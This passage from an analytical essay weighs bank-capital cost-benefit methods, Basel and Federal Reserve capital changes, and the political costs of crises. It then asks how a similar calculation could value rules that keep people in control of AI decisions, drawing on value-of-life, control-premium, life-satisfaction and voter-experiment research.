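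Capital had a clearer effect on the severity of crises. For each extra percentage point of capital relative to total assets, annual output growth was 0.18 percentage points higher in the five years after a crisis began, and lending growth was 0.29 points higher. This is probably because banks with more capital can keep lending during the recession.

The case for the rule based on milder crises alone again depends on whether crises leave lasting damage. By a rough calculation, growth that is 0.18 points faster for five years leaves output about 0.9% higher at the end. Discounted at 5%, the gain over those five years totals about 2.4% of a year's output. If 4.5% of years bring a crisis, that is worth 0.11% of output a year. Estimates of the cost of such a point of capital range from 0.045% in the study by Miles and colleagues to 0.15% in Cline's, so the benefit could be larger or smaller than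 the cost. If the 0.9% gain is permanent, though, the total rises to about 17% of a year's output, which is worth nearly 0.8% a year, far more than the cost.

The same historical data also cast doubt on the cost estimate. De Bandt and colleagues drew 500 random samples of years well away from any crisis and looked for signs that more capital reduced lending. Only 13 samples showed a statistically significant reduction. The relationship between capital and economic growth was mostly positive, though rarely significant. Such correlations may miss a cost of 0.09% of output, which is very small compared with an economy's normal fluctuations. Still, the evidence doesn't support the view that the 2010 assessment understated the cost.

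Bank capital may therefore be worth having for a reason the original calculation left out. According to Aikman and colleagues (2018), counting the effect on severity as well as the effect on frequency would raise the best ratio by about two points. If the effect on severity replaced the effect on frequency, the result would depend on figures that the 2010 assessment did not contain.

### The argument over "guesstimates"

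John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015) that figures like these are only "guesstimates". He worked through six financial rules, including the Basel III capital requirements, and concluded that analysts could not produce precise and reliable numbers. Rules of this size affect the whole economy, so analysts have to use the same disputed models that central banks use to set interest rates. Finance also changes over time, and a relationship measured in old data may not hold under the new rule. Coates opposed legal requirements for regulators to quantify costs and benefits for courts to check, because he expected these requirements to disguise discretionary choices as calculation. He did not object to regulators thinking in terms of costs and benefits.

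Eric Posner and Glen Weyl replied in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations* (2015) that a regulator has to choose some requirement, and that one who doesn't estimate its effects is still guessing at them, but less openly. They also expected rough estimates to improve as agencies used them, just as valuations in environmental regulation had.

Coates is more convincing on precision. After nine more years of research, estimates of the best capital ratio covered a wider range than the 10–15% implied in 2010, and the leading historical study contradicted the mechanism the calculation relied on. An analyst who wanted to recommend either 11% or 20% could find a respectable study to support it.

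Posner and Weyl are right that the exercise taught regulators something. Researchers now have good reason to doubt that crises do only temporary damage and that shareholders ignore a bank's safety. Most of the evidence also points the same way on the most important question in 2010, whether banks should have more capital than they had before the crisis. And Brooke and colleagues valued their trust in other reforms at five points of capital, which critics can challenge more easily than a purely verbal judgement.

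The standard of quantification in finance is therefore lower than its equations suggest. Regulators had enough evidence to decide whether to raise or lower capital requirements, but much less to choose between, say, 13% and 14%.

### The Bank of England's cut to 13%

The Bank of England made that choice in December 2025. Its Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the financial system, had set a benchmark of 14% for Tier 1 capital in 2015 and kept it in 2019. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) announced a new benchmark of 13%, equivalent to about 11% in common equity. The 13% consists of an underlying best ratio of 11% plus two percentage points to make up for risks that the official risk weights measure badly.

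The committee acknowledged that 13% was towards the lower end of the range likely to maximise long-run growth, and at the lower end of outside academic estimates. The old benchmark was already below most other estimates, largely because the committee trusted the resolution regime, supervision, and the separation of ordinary banking from riskier business. The committee also intended to raise one part of the requirement in good times and release it in bad ones. In 2025 it reaffirmed all these judgements.

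The new evidence on costs and benefits did not clearly favour a cut. The committee thought the economic cost of capital might have fallen, because shareholders' required returns had moved closer to the interest rates banks pay on debt. That alone would be a reason to require more capital. The evidence on benefits was mixed. British households and businesses owed less than before and banks were lending more carefully, but global risks, including those from government debt, had grown.

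The committee justified the cut by saying that banks' assets had become less risky on average, that some banks had become less important to the financial system, and that new rules due in January 2027 would measure risk better. The last reason is stronger than the first. Better measurement reduces the need for extra capital to cover measurement errors. But the fall in average risk weights had already reduced the capital that the old benchmark implied, by around £60 billion on the banks' current balance sheets. A capital ratio adjusts for safer assets automatically, so safer assets do not by themselves explain why the ratio should fall too.

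The Bank of England also expected actual requirements to drop to around 13% once the new rules took effect, so the benchmark moved to where requirements were already going. That may well be the right level, but the committee warned that going materially lower could cause significant losses of output. A regulator could have used the same evidence to justify staying at 14%.

### The American proposals of 2026

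On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies proposed changes that would lower capital requirements for most banks. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) set out the effects on the common equity that banks must have in a staff memo to the Federal Reserve's board, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*. The changes for the largest and most international banks are as follows.

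| Change | Effect on required common equity |
|---|---|
| New method of measuring risk | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge for the eight most systemically important banks | −3.8% |
| Stress tests: trading and operational losses | −4.3% |
| Stress tests: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a bank that needed a ratio of 11% would need about 10.5% after a cut of 4.8%. Requirements would fall by 5.2% for the next tier of large banks and by 7.8% for banks with assets below $100 billion.

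The memo is precise about capital but gives no figures for the economic effects. Aiken and colleagues expect simpler rules to make banks more efficient and lower requirements to support lending. They also hope to bring back some of the lending that has moved to firms outside the banking rules. They accept that smaller banks could become less resilient but do not expect the effect to be material. They conclude that the benefits justify the costs, without estimating any change in output or in the probability of a crisis.

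The 2010 averages can illustrate such an estimate. Cutting the ratio from 11% to 10.5% would raise the annual probability of a crisis by about 0.2 percentage points and save about 0.045% of output by making loans cheaper. If a crisis costs 63% of a year's output, the extra risk costs 0.13%, nearly three times the saving. At 19%, the extra risk costs 0.04%, so the cut is just worthwhile. These figures do not measure the effect of the American proposals, because the definitions of capital have changed since 2010 and other safeguards have been added. They do show that whether a cut brings a net benefit depends on the assumed cost of a crisis, which the memo does not discuss.

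The formal proposals contain longer analyses. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), which covers the surcharge, estimates how the scores and surcharges of the eight banks would change under the proposal and three alternatives. The surcharge also has a different logic from the 2010 calculation. It is meant to make the expected damage from each bank's failure more nearly equal, so a bank whose collapse would do more harm must be less likely to collapse. This logic can rank banks against one another, but a regulator must still judge separately how much expected damage is acceptable.

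Critics of higher requirements had earlier also complained about missing numbers. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Committee Submits Comment Letter on Basel Finalization* objected that the agencies' 2023 plan to raise capital failed to "quantify or substantiate" its benefits. The complaint was reasonable, and the same standard should apply to a plan to lower capital. Rodríguez Fernández (2025) makes a serious case against ever-higher capital in *Beyond 'More Is Better'*, arguing that beyond some threshold the efficiency costs grow while the marginal benefits decline, and that risk moves to less regulated lenders. A regulator who relies on this argument needs some evidence of where the threshold lies.

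The main rules were not yet final at the beginning of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). The Federal Reserve had finalised separate changes to its stress tests on 30 September (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### Political costs

All these calculations measure a crisis by lost output. De Bandt and colleagues point out that this ignores non-economic harms, such as political instability, and people's dislike of uncertain incomes. They also cite the International Monetary Fund's finding that income inequality rose more in economies that lost more output and jobs soon after the 2008 crisis, but the calculations value a 1% loss of output the same whoever bears it.

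*Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, compared voting after financial crises with voting at other times, using the results of more than 800 general elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. The vote share of far-right parties rose by an average of 30% after a crisis. This is a relative increase, so parties with 10% of the vote would reach 13%. Parliaments also became more polarised and governments had smaller majorities, which makes it harder to pass laws when the economy needs a response.

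Funke and his co-authors did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that did not start in the financial system. The comparison suggests that lost income alone does not explain the voting, so a cost-benefit analysis that added political damage to lost output would not simply count the same loss twice. Financial crises may have an additional effect because voters blame bankers and the governments that rescued them.

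The data do not show how large that cost should be. An analyst could multiply the change in vote share by the fall in the probability of a crisis, but this would give an expected number of votes, and there is no rate for converting votes into output. People could also dispute whether the change is a cost or a benefit. People who vote for a far-right party are expressing a political preference, and a central bank that recorded their votes as a harm would be taking sides in an election. Counting weak governments would be more neutral, although some voters may want a government that can do less. Bank regulators did not need to answer these questions because lost output was usually enough to justify more capital than banks had in 2010.

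## What would the same calculation need for disempowerment?

Suppose a government requires that a person understand every AI-assisted decision about welfare benefits, loans or policing before it takes effect, and have the power to reverse it. Written like the bank capital formula, the net benefit of this rule is

*N = (q₀ − q₁) × D − C*

Here *q₀* is the annual probability that a lasting loss of control begins without the rule, and *q₁* is that probability with the rule. *D* is the size of the loss, and *C* is the rule's annual cost. The table compares these inputs with the ones the Basel Committee used in 2010.

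| Input | Bank capital | Rule that keeps people in charge | Evidence for such a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the loss | About 4.5% a year, from lists of past crises | Chance that a lasting loss of control begins in a given year | Opinion surveys, but no record of past cases |
| Size of the loss | 19% to 158% of a year's output | Harm to people who have lost control | No agreed unit |
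| Effect on the probability | From 4.6% to 3.0% for the first extra point of capital | Fall in the probability because of the rule | Arguments, but no estimate |
| Cost of the rule | 0.09% of output a year for each point | Reviewers' time, delays and slower use of AI | Ordinary methods would work for a specific rule |

### Three inputs and the evidence for them

Economists can count banking crises because each one starts in a particular year, and a country that recovers from one may have another. Humanity could permanently lose control only once, and a gradual loss might have no identifiable first year.

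The available probabilities are therefore opinions. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience answered nearly the same question, and their mean was 50.5%. It was probably higher in part because worried people were more likely to attend.

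None of these figures is an annual probability. A 5% chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% a year, while a 16.2% chance spread over 20 years is about 0.9% a year. Two reasonable readings of the same survey therefore differ by a factor of 17. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so an analyst would have to guess how to divide the probability between them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that a probability of extinction is uninformative without a stated period and assumptions.

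Historical data on democratic decline are a partial substitute. V-Dem, a research project that scores how democratic countries have been since 1789, has 25,464 scores on its liberal democracy index, each for one country in one year. Only 36, about one in 700, show a larger one-year fall than the United States had in 2025. An analyst could use such a frequency much as the Basel Committee used its lists of crises. But the largest fall on record happened in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded, and the Dutch regained their democracy after the war. Cases like this are of little use for estimating how often AI would permanently displace voters.

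The rule's effect on the probability is even harder to estimate. The bank models drew on decades of data about banks with different amounts of capital, but no similar record exists for countries with strict and lax rules on AI oversight. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that more data would not solve the problem, because companies adapt to rules. They may redesign a product to fall outside a regulated category, or pass the risk on to their customers, so the harm moves elsewhere. The people who carry out a rule adapt too. An official who has to approve 300 AI decisions a day may stop reading them, and the government would then be paying for oversight it doesn't get.

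Paz goes too far in concluding that better risk models cannot fix this kind of regulation. Banks also adapt to rules, yet regulators still produced useful estimates. Paz instead suggests simulating how companies and officials would respond. Simulations could expose a badly designed rule, but they would not provide *q₁*, because Paz values them for revealing unintended consequences and does not expect them to predict outcomes.

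The cost is much easier to estimate. If officials spend ten minutes on each of 6 million decisions a year, they spend a million hours, which at £30 an hour comes to £30 million. Economists could also estimate how much output the country would lose by adopting AI more slowly. Unlike the cost of bank capital in the 2010 calculation, this cost would probably grow every year, because the faster and more accurate AI becomes, the more output a country loses by making it wait for a person.

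### When output rises as control falls

The most important difference is in how to measure the size of the loss. Regulators could subtract the cost of a capital rule from its benefit because both were measured in output, but disempowerment could occur without reducing output.

Suppose the oversight rule costs 0.5% of output a year, slightly less than the 0.54% cost of raising bank capital from 7% to 13% in the 2010 figures. Suppose also that an effective version of the rule lowers the annual probability of losing control by one percentage point. The table includes only effects on output. In its third row, replacing people with AI permanently raises output by 2%, which is worth 42% of a year's output at the Basel Committee's discount rate of 5%.

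| Case | Fall in probability (points) | Output lost if the event happens (%) | Benefit (% of output a year) | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital raised from 7% to 13% | 4.1 | 63 | 2.58 | 0.54 | 2.04 |
| Effective oversight rule, output unaffected by loss of control | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Effective oversight rule, output 2% higher after loss of control | 1 | −42 | −0.42 | 0.50 | −0.92 |
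| Oversight rule that officials ignore | 0 | Any | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

If losing control leaves output unchanged, the rule has no measured benefit and fails the test by its full cost, however likely the loss is and however well the rule works. If losing control raises output, the analysis also counts the output given up through prevention as a cost, so an effective rule scores worse than one that officials ignore. Better probability estimates would not fix this, because the analysis counts output but not the human control that the rule protects.

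Output and self-government have already moved in opposite directions, for reasons unrelated to AI. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in its history. V-Dem's experts saw the sharpest declines in limits on the executive, the rule of law, individual liberties and freedom of expression. American output grew by 2.1% after inflation in 2025, and it grew in all 50 states, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). An analyst who looked only at output would have missed the decline in democracy, though one year of growth does not prove that the decline was harmless, because economic damage may take longer to appear.

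### Three kinds of loss

A calculation that counted more than output would have to separate three harms.

People may become poorer, sicker or less safe after they lose influence. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, extends the comparison with oil-funded states to living standards. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This claim is hard to reconcile with Saudi Arabia, a rich country whose government spends heavily on its citizens. Losing influence therefore carries a risk of material losses, and their size depends on how those who hold power use it.

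These losses fit the bank formula. If output fell permanently by 10%, starting 30 years after people lost control, the loss would be

*10 × 21 / 1.05³⁰ = 49*

or 49% of a year's output. Lowering the probability by one point would then be worth 0.49% of output a year, just under the rule's cost of 0.5%. At a discount rate of 2.5% it would be worth about 1.95%, nearly four times the cost. Here the discount rate matters even more than it did for banks, because the harm starts so late.

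The analyst would need to measure people's incomes as well as total output, since a country could grow richer while most of its people grew poorer. In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) multiplies GDP per person by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has everything. With average output of $50,000 and a Gini coefficient of 0.41, the adjusted figure is $29,500. Kandasamy finds that the adjusted measure has done worse than ordinary GDP per person in all seven G7 economies since 2010. The comparison exaggerates the gap, though, because Kandasamy divides figures that already exclude inflation by consumer prices, which removes most of the inflation a second time.

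A separate harm is losing the ability to correct mistakes. Suppose an AI system that allocates public investment makes an error that reduces output by 1% a year. The total loss is about 2.9% of a year's output if people notice and reverse the error after three years, and 21% if nobody can ever reverse it. The power to correct the error is therefore worth about 18% of a year's output in this example.

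The loss of the general ability to correct mistakes fits the formula poorly. The Basel Committee could estimate the cost of a banking crisis because dozens had already happened. To value the ability to correct mistakes, an analyst would need a list of errors that nobody has made yet, with a probability and a duration for each. The analyst would also have to avoid counting the same damage twice, because an error that can't be reversed may be what makes people poorer.

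Finally, people may value agency or self-government for its own sake. If an AI system ran a town without making mistakes, always chose what residents would have voted for, and left their incomes the same as under an elected council, the residents would still have no say. Some people would count that as a harm even though it doesn't reduce output, while others would put the harm at zero. The bank formula can't help them settle the disagreement, because lost output is zero either way.

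### What researchers can measure

The largest body of evidence on individual agency comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied people's conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that users would come to believe something false, that they would hand over moral judgements, and that they would hand over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values.

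Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have taken an action that did not reflect their values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never tell it, and someone with a distorted belief may not realize it is distorted. Users with distorted beliefs rated their conversations higher than average, while users who had acted against their values gave much lower ratings.

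Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human judgements, and more than 95% were within one level. The scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe", so the rate of severe cases is less certain than a figure like 0.076% suggests. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this came from a change in the AI, in its users, or in which users chose to leave ratings.

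The study also defines disempowerment narrowly. Prisoners who understand their circumstances and act on their own values count as empowered within their situation. Under this definition, researchers might find no disempowerment in a country that had abolished elections.

V-Dem's index covers some of what this definition leaves out. It combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, equal civil liberties and the rule of law (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). Experts on each country score most of the underlying indicators, usually five or more experts per indicator. The scores are uncertain. V-Dem's range for the United States in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, though all of it is well below the 2024 estimate of 0.75. Experts score election indicators only in election years, so the 2025 figures still use the 2024 elections.

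The index might miss a loss of control to AI. Its main components describe institutions, and courts and parliaments could keep working normally while officials approved AI decisions they did not understand. Nord and colleagues count whether elected officials hold power in practice, which might capture some of this loss, but their listed components do not include the ability to explain or reverse an AI system's decisions.

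Even with agreed scores, researchers have to decide how to combine them. Nord and colleagues report four world averages.

| How countries count | World level of democracy in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Equally | Back to 1995 |
| By population | Back to 1978 |
| By territory | Back to 1989 |
| By size of economy | Lowest in over 50 years |

The average democracy score, weighted by size of economy, has fallen by more than 36% since 2000. Part of such a fall can happen without any country becoming less democratic, because an autocracy whose economy grows quickly gets more weight. An average weighted by population is probably closer to what most people mean by a loss of democracy, but choosing it involves a judgement about whose democracy counts, which can't be made from the experts' scores alone.

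Kandasamy's Human Utility Factor contains stronger judgements. It multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability into one number that regulators could use to limit automation. The agency score depends on how much of the time saved by automation goes to family and rest, how many people have jobs, and whether wages are high enough to live on. It does not include voting, the right to appeal or the power to reverse a decision. The wellbeing score depends on time for family and time for rest. Kandasamy gives each an exponent of 0.5, so doubling either one raises the score by 41%. The economic stability score combines output, inequality and employment.

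Contrary to what Kandasamy says, multiplying the scores lets one compensate for another unless a score is zero. Doubling wellbeing, for example, exactly makes up for halving agency. Kandasamy's settings for a country like Canada show this effect. Suppose automation takes over 20 hours of a 40-hour working week, and people gain seven hours for family and seven for rest.

| Score | No automation | 20 hours automated |
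|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Wellbeing | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| Economic stability | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Human Utility Factor | 0.90 | 1.36 |

The result in the second column is close to 1.37, the best Kandasamy reports for this case, even though agency is about a quarter lower than without automation. The same problem was more extreme when Kandasamy trained software agents to maximise the score in a simulated economy with American settings. Agency fell from about 0.95 to 0.65–0.75, while the overall score rose to 1.4–1.7. Kandasamy therefore recommends that governments enforce a separate minimum for sharing the gains from automation. That would protect people's time and income but would not give them more say over AI.

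Researchers have not settled on a measure of control even in theory. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes that a measure should avoid assumptions about what people want, separate steering from luck, have a meaningful zero and one, and support an index of loss. A measure called POWER, which averages how well someone could do across many possible goals, fails the first two tests. Under POWER, citizens who received a generous allowance whatever they did could score highly while controlling nothing. Another measure, called empowerment, captures how much a person's actions can affect the future, but not whether the effects matter to that person.

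A measure that passed all these tests would still not give the size of the loss in the formula. Suppose everyone agreed that the oversight rule would prevent a permanent fall of 0.18 on V-Dem's index, the size of the American decline in 2025, and that it would cost 0.5% of output, or $150 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Two citizens who read the index the same way could still disagree about whether the rule was worth it. One might think the price far too high, while the other might gladly pay ten times as much.

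## Can agency and democratic voice be valued in money?

Governments already put a monetary value on saving lives, which many people consider priceless. Sunstein reports that in 2021 leading American agencies counted each death prevented by a rule as a benefit of about $11 million. Economists estimated such figures even though lives are not bought and sold in a market. They have used similar methods, and some different ones, to study how much people value making their own choices and living in a democracy.

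### How death got an official price

Officials once measured the cost of a death mainly by lost earnings, so a retired person's death counted as costing almost nothing. Measuring disempowerment by lost output has the same flaw, because it values people only for what they produce.

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed relying instead on people's willingness to pay for a slightly lower risk of death. Few people can say what they would pay to avoid certain death, but people accept or refuse small risks all the time.

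Wages provide much of the evidence. Suppose two building jobs differ only in how dangerous they are. The riskier one kills one more worker a year in every 10,000 and pays $1,000 a year more. The value of a statistical life is the extra pay divided by the extra risk:

*$1,000 / (1/10,000) = $10 million*

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance which worker will die. The figure is not a price at which any worker would agree to be killed. Real jobs also differ in skill, comfort and location, so economists must separate the payment for danger from everything else that affects wages.

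Regulators can use an official price to count deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, but the result doesn't always settle the decision. In an example with invented figures, Sunstein considers a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The rule costs $1.2 billion a year and prevents 60 deaths, valued at $540 million, along with injuries and damage valued at $200 million. Its costs exceed these benefits by $460 million. But most of the people it would save are children under six, most of whom would otherwise die because of a parent's driving error. Sunstein thinks the parents' anguish and other unpriced effects could still justify the rule.

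### From death to disempowerment

Jones (2025) applied the value of a statistical life to the possibility that AI kills everyone, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year of American output per person, about $85,000. But the payment protects several decades of life, so people could spread it over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, at 5–10% of income a year. They should spend less if the money does little to reduce the risk.

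Jones combines these considerations in one equation:

*s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V*

Here *s* is the share of output to spend on safety, and *δ* is the risk of extinction. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. American consumption was about $56,000 per person in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an *η* of 0.01, which Jones considers low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

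In the full model, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that spending can eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the figure to 29.5%.

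Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was ideal.

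In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to the distant future. The value of life is the best-supported number in this kind of argument. Jones had no data on how much safety a given sum would buy, so the results vary widely.

The calculation does not apply to disempowerment, because the only disaster in Jones's model is death. In the 2023 survey that Jones cites, some of the risk AI researchers reported was that people would survive but be permanently disempowered. To include this outcome, an analyst would have to multiply *V* by the share of life's value that a disempowered person loses. The table does this for Jones's main case, keeping the probability and the effectiveness of spending the same.

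| Share of life's value lost | Best spending (% of output a year) |
|---|---|
| All of it, as in death | 15.8 |
| Half | 8.3 |
| A quarter | 0.6 |
| A fifth or less | 0 |

The first two results come from Jones, since losing half of a life's value has the same effect in the model as valuing life at $5 million. The others come from solving the same equation with smaller losses. Someone who cares only about comfort might put the share of life's value lost at zero, while someone who would rather die than live without freedom would put it above one.

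Wage data can't settle this disagreement, because employers pay more for jobs with a higher risk of death, but no employer offers extra pay for a 1-in-10,000 chance of permanently losing the vote. Workers can also reduce their own risk of death by changing jobs, whereas nobody can pay to protect only themselves from the end of democracy. Death is the same outcome for everyone who suffers it, while disempowerment can be partial and happen too slowly for people to notice.

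### What people pay to decide for themselves

Laboratory experiments measure the value of control more directly, though only for small choices. The main difficulty is that people may keep control because they expect to make more money with it.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate the value people place on making a decision from the value of its outcomes. Each participant could choose a project personally or let another participant choose, and stated the least effort the other person would have to make for delegation to be acceptable. At that level of effort, the participant was indifferent between keeping control and delegating. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes, and participants later valued the same two gambles with no decision attached. A large majority valued the delegation gamble more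 highly, so they must have been giving up money for the right to decide.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz to measure how much money people would give up for control. Each participant estimated their chance of answering certain questions correctly and a partner's chance of answering others correctly. Participants then chose between betting on their own answers and betting on their partner's. Someone who expected to succeed 40% of the time and the partner to succeed 45% of the time would give up 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average by betting $20 on their own answer. Based on their estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control.

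People varied widely around the average. In the 2012 working paper of the same title, Owens and colleagues report on 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware. The researchers could estimate a personal price of control for 69 participants. By the more cautious of two methods, 45 of them put no value on control, 18 paid to keep it and six paid to avoid it. The average price was $0.62 by this method and $1.19 by the other, out of expected earnings of about $8.

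Participants often bet on themselves when their partner's chance of success was slightly better than their own, but almost never when it was more than 20 percentage points better. This suggests that people who value control might still hand decisions to a much more accurate AI system, although the partner in the experiment was human.

The experiments may understate the value of control. Most participants saw their own probability estimates as they placed their bets, which made it obvious when they were giving up money. Participants in a separate group, who saw the questions instead of their estimates, bet on themselves more often. Giving participants more information about their partners did not clearly reduce how much they would pay for control, so their preference for it was probably not just a dislike of the unknown.

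It is less clear what participants were paying for. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that separated the motives of independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. Political freedom has more to do with independence from others, and democratic voice involves some power over what a government does. The laboratory evidence is therefore a better guide to whether people want to manage their own affairs than to how much they value a vote.

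### Life satisfaction in Swiss cantons

Economists can also study the value of democracy through how satisfied people say they are with their lives. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer used interviews with more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland from the early 1990s. The 26 Swiss cantons differ in how easily citizens can propose laws and call referendums. Frey and Stutzer scored these rights from 1 to 6 and found that people in cantons with stronger rights were more satisfied with their lives, after allowing for income, employment and other personal characteristics.

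Frey and Stutzer also compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal policies but generally cannot vote on them. Stronger democratic rights were associated with a smaller increase in satisfaction among foreigners than among citizens. They concluded that people benefit from taking part as well as from the resulting policies. This comparison comes closer than most to measuring the value of self-government for its own sake, though citizens and foreigners differ in many other ways.

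In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (2008), David Dorn and colleagues tested this result with newer Swiss data. They found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they allowed for cultural differences between language regions. French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker referendum rights, so the original comparison may have reflected differences in how French and German speakers answer questions about happiness. Switzerland also has only 26 cantons to compare, however many people researchers interview in each.

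Even a firm result would be hard to convert into money. The usual method is to find the rise in income that would increase satisfaction by the same amount. Suppose a democratic right adds 0.1 points on a ten-point scale and every doubling of income adds 0.2 points. The right is then worth half a doubling, which is a 41% rise in income. If a doubling of income adds 0.4 points instead, the right is worth a 19% rise. The weaker the link between income and satisfaction, the more valuable everything else appears, so a small error in measuring that link has a large effect on the estimated value of the right.

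Sunstein considers satisfaction data too coarse for most regulatory decisions. Such data can show the effects of divorce or unemployment, but not those of a small change in air quality, and the effect of a right to question an AI decision would probably be just as hard to detect. Sunstein also cites a survey by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues in which people cared about freedoms and self-expression as well as happiness. A measure of satisfaction alone could miss the loss of these things, especially if people had got used to living without them. The main advantage of willingness to pay is that it should, in principle, capture everything people care about.

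### What voters trade for democratic principles

Nearly all Americans say they support democracy. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how far they would sacrifice their other preferences for it. In 2018, 1,691 American voters made 21,604 choices between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' ages, professions, parties and policies varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying the governor should ignore unfavourable court rulings by judges from the other party.

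An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. In contests with combinations of party and policy common in real elections, the loss was only 3.5 percentage points. When a candidate from the voter's own party took an undemocratic position and the opponent came from the other party, support fell from 63.1% to 54.8%, so only about 13% of the candidate's supporters defected. The great majority of the same respondents had correctly identified such practices as undemocratic in an earlier survey, so ignorance does not explain these results.

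Graham and Svolik also tested the idea on a real election. The night before Montana's special congressional election in 2017, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Politically moderate areas turned against the candidate, while voters in strongly partisan areas stayed loyal to their party.

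The researchers' model is close to one that could produce a price in money. With a single policy issue, the value of a candidate to a voter is

*u = −α(x − y)² − δM*

where *x* is the voter's preferred policy and *y* is the candidate's. *M* is 1 if the candidate takes an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise. The weights *α* and *δ* show how much the voter cares about policy and about democracy, so *δ/α* is the value of democracy measured in policy distance. On average, Graham and Svolik estimate that it equals about half the difference between a voter's favourite and least favourite policies.

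A future experiment could replace the policy with a household's tax bill. If voters split evenly between a candidate who would raise their taxes by $400 a year and one who would leave their taxes unchanged but violate a democratic norm, avoiding that violation would be worth about $400 a year to a typical voter.

However, that would be the price of one violation by one state legislator. Graham and Svolik chose limited violations because elected leaders usually weaken democracy by small, apparently legal steps. Voters who overlook one of these steps have not agreed to give up elections. The experiment is better evidence about whether voters would stop a gradual loss of democracy than about how bad that loss would be. Its results on the first question are discouraging, because small violations could add up to a large loss even if voters would have rejected it in a single choice.

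### The effect of democracy on output

The most useful estimate for a cost-benefit analysis is how much democracy affects income. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, classified 175 countries as democratic or not in each year from 1960 to 2010. They recorded 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes away from it.

Dictatorships often fall during recessions, so simply comparing countries before and after they become democratic would be misleading. As Acemoglu told MIT News, a new democracy may have low output for several years while it recovers from a slump that began under the old government. The researchers therefore compared countries whose output had followed similar paths over the previous four years, and allowed for permanent differences between countries.

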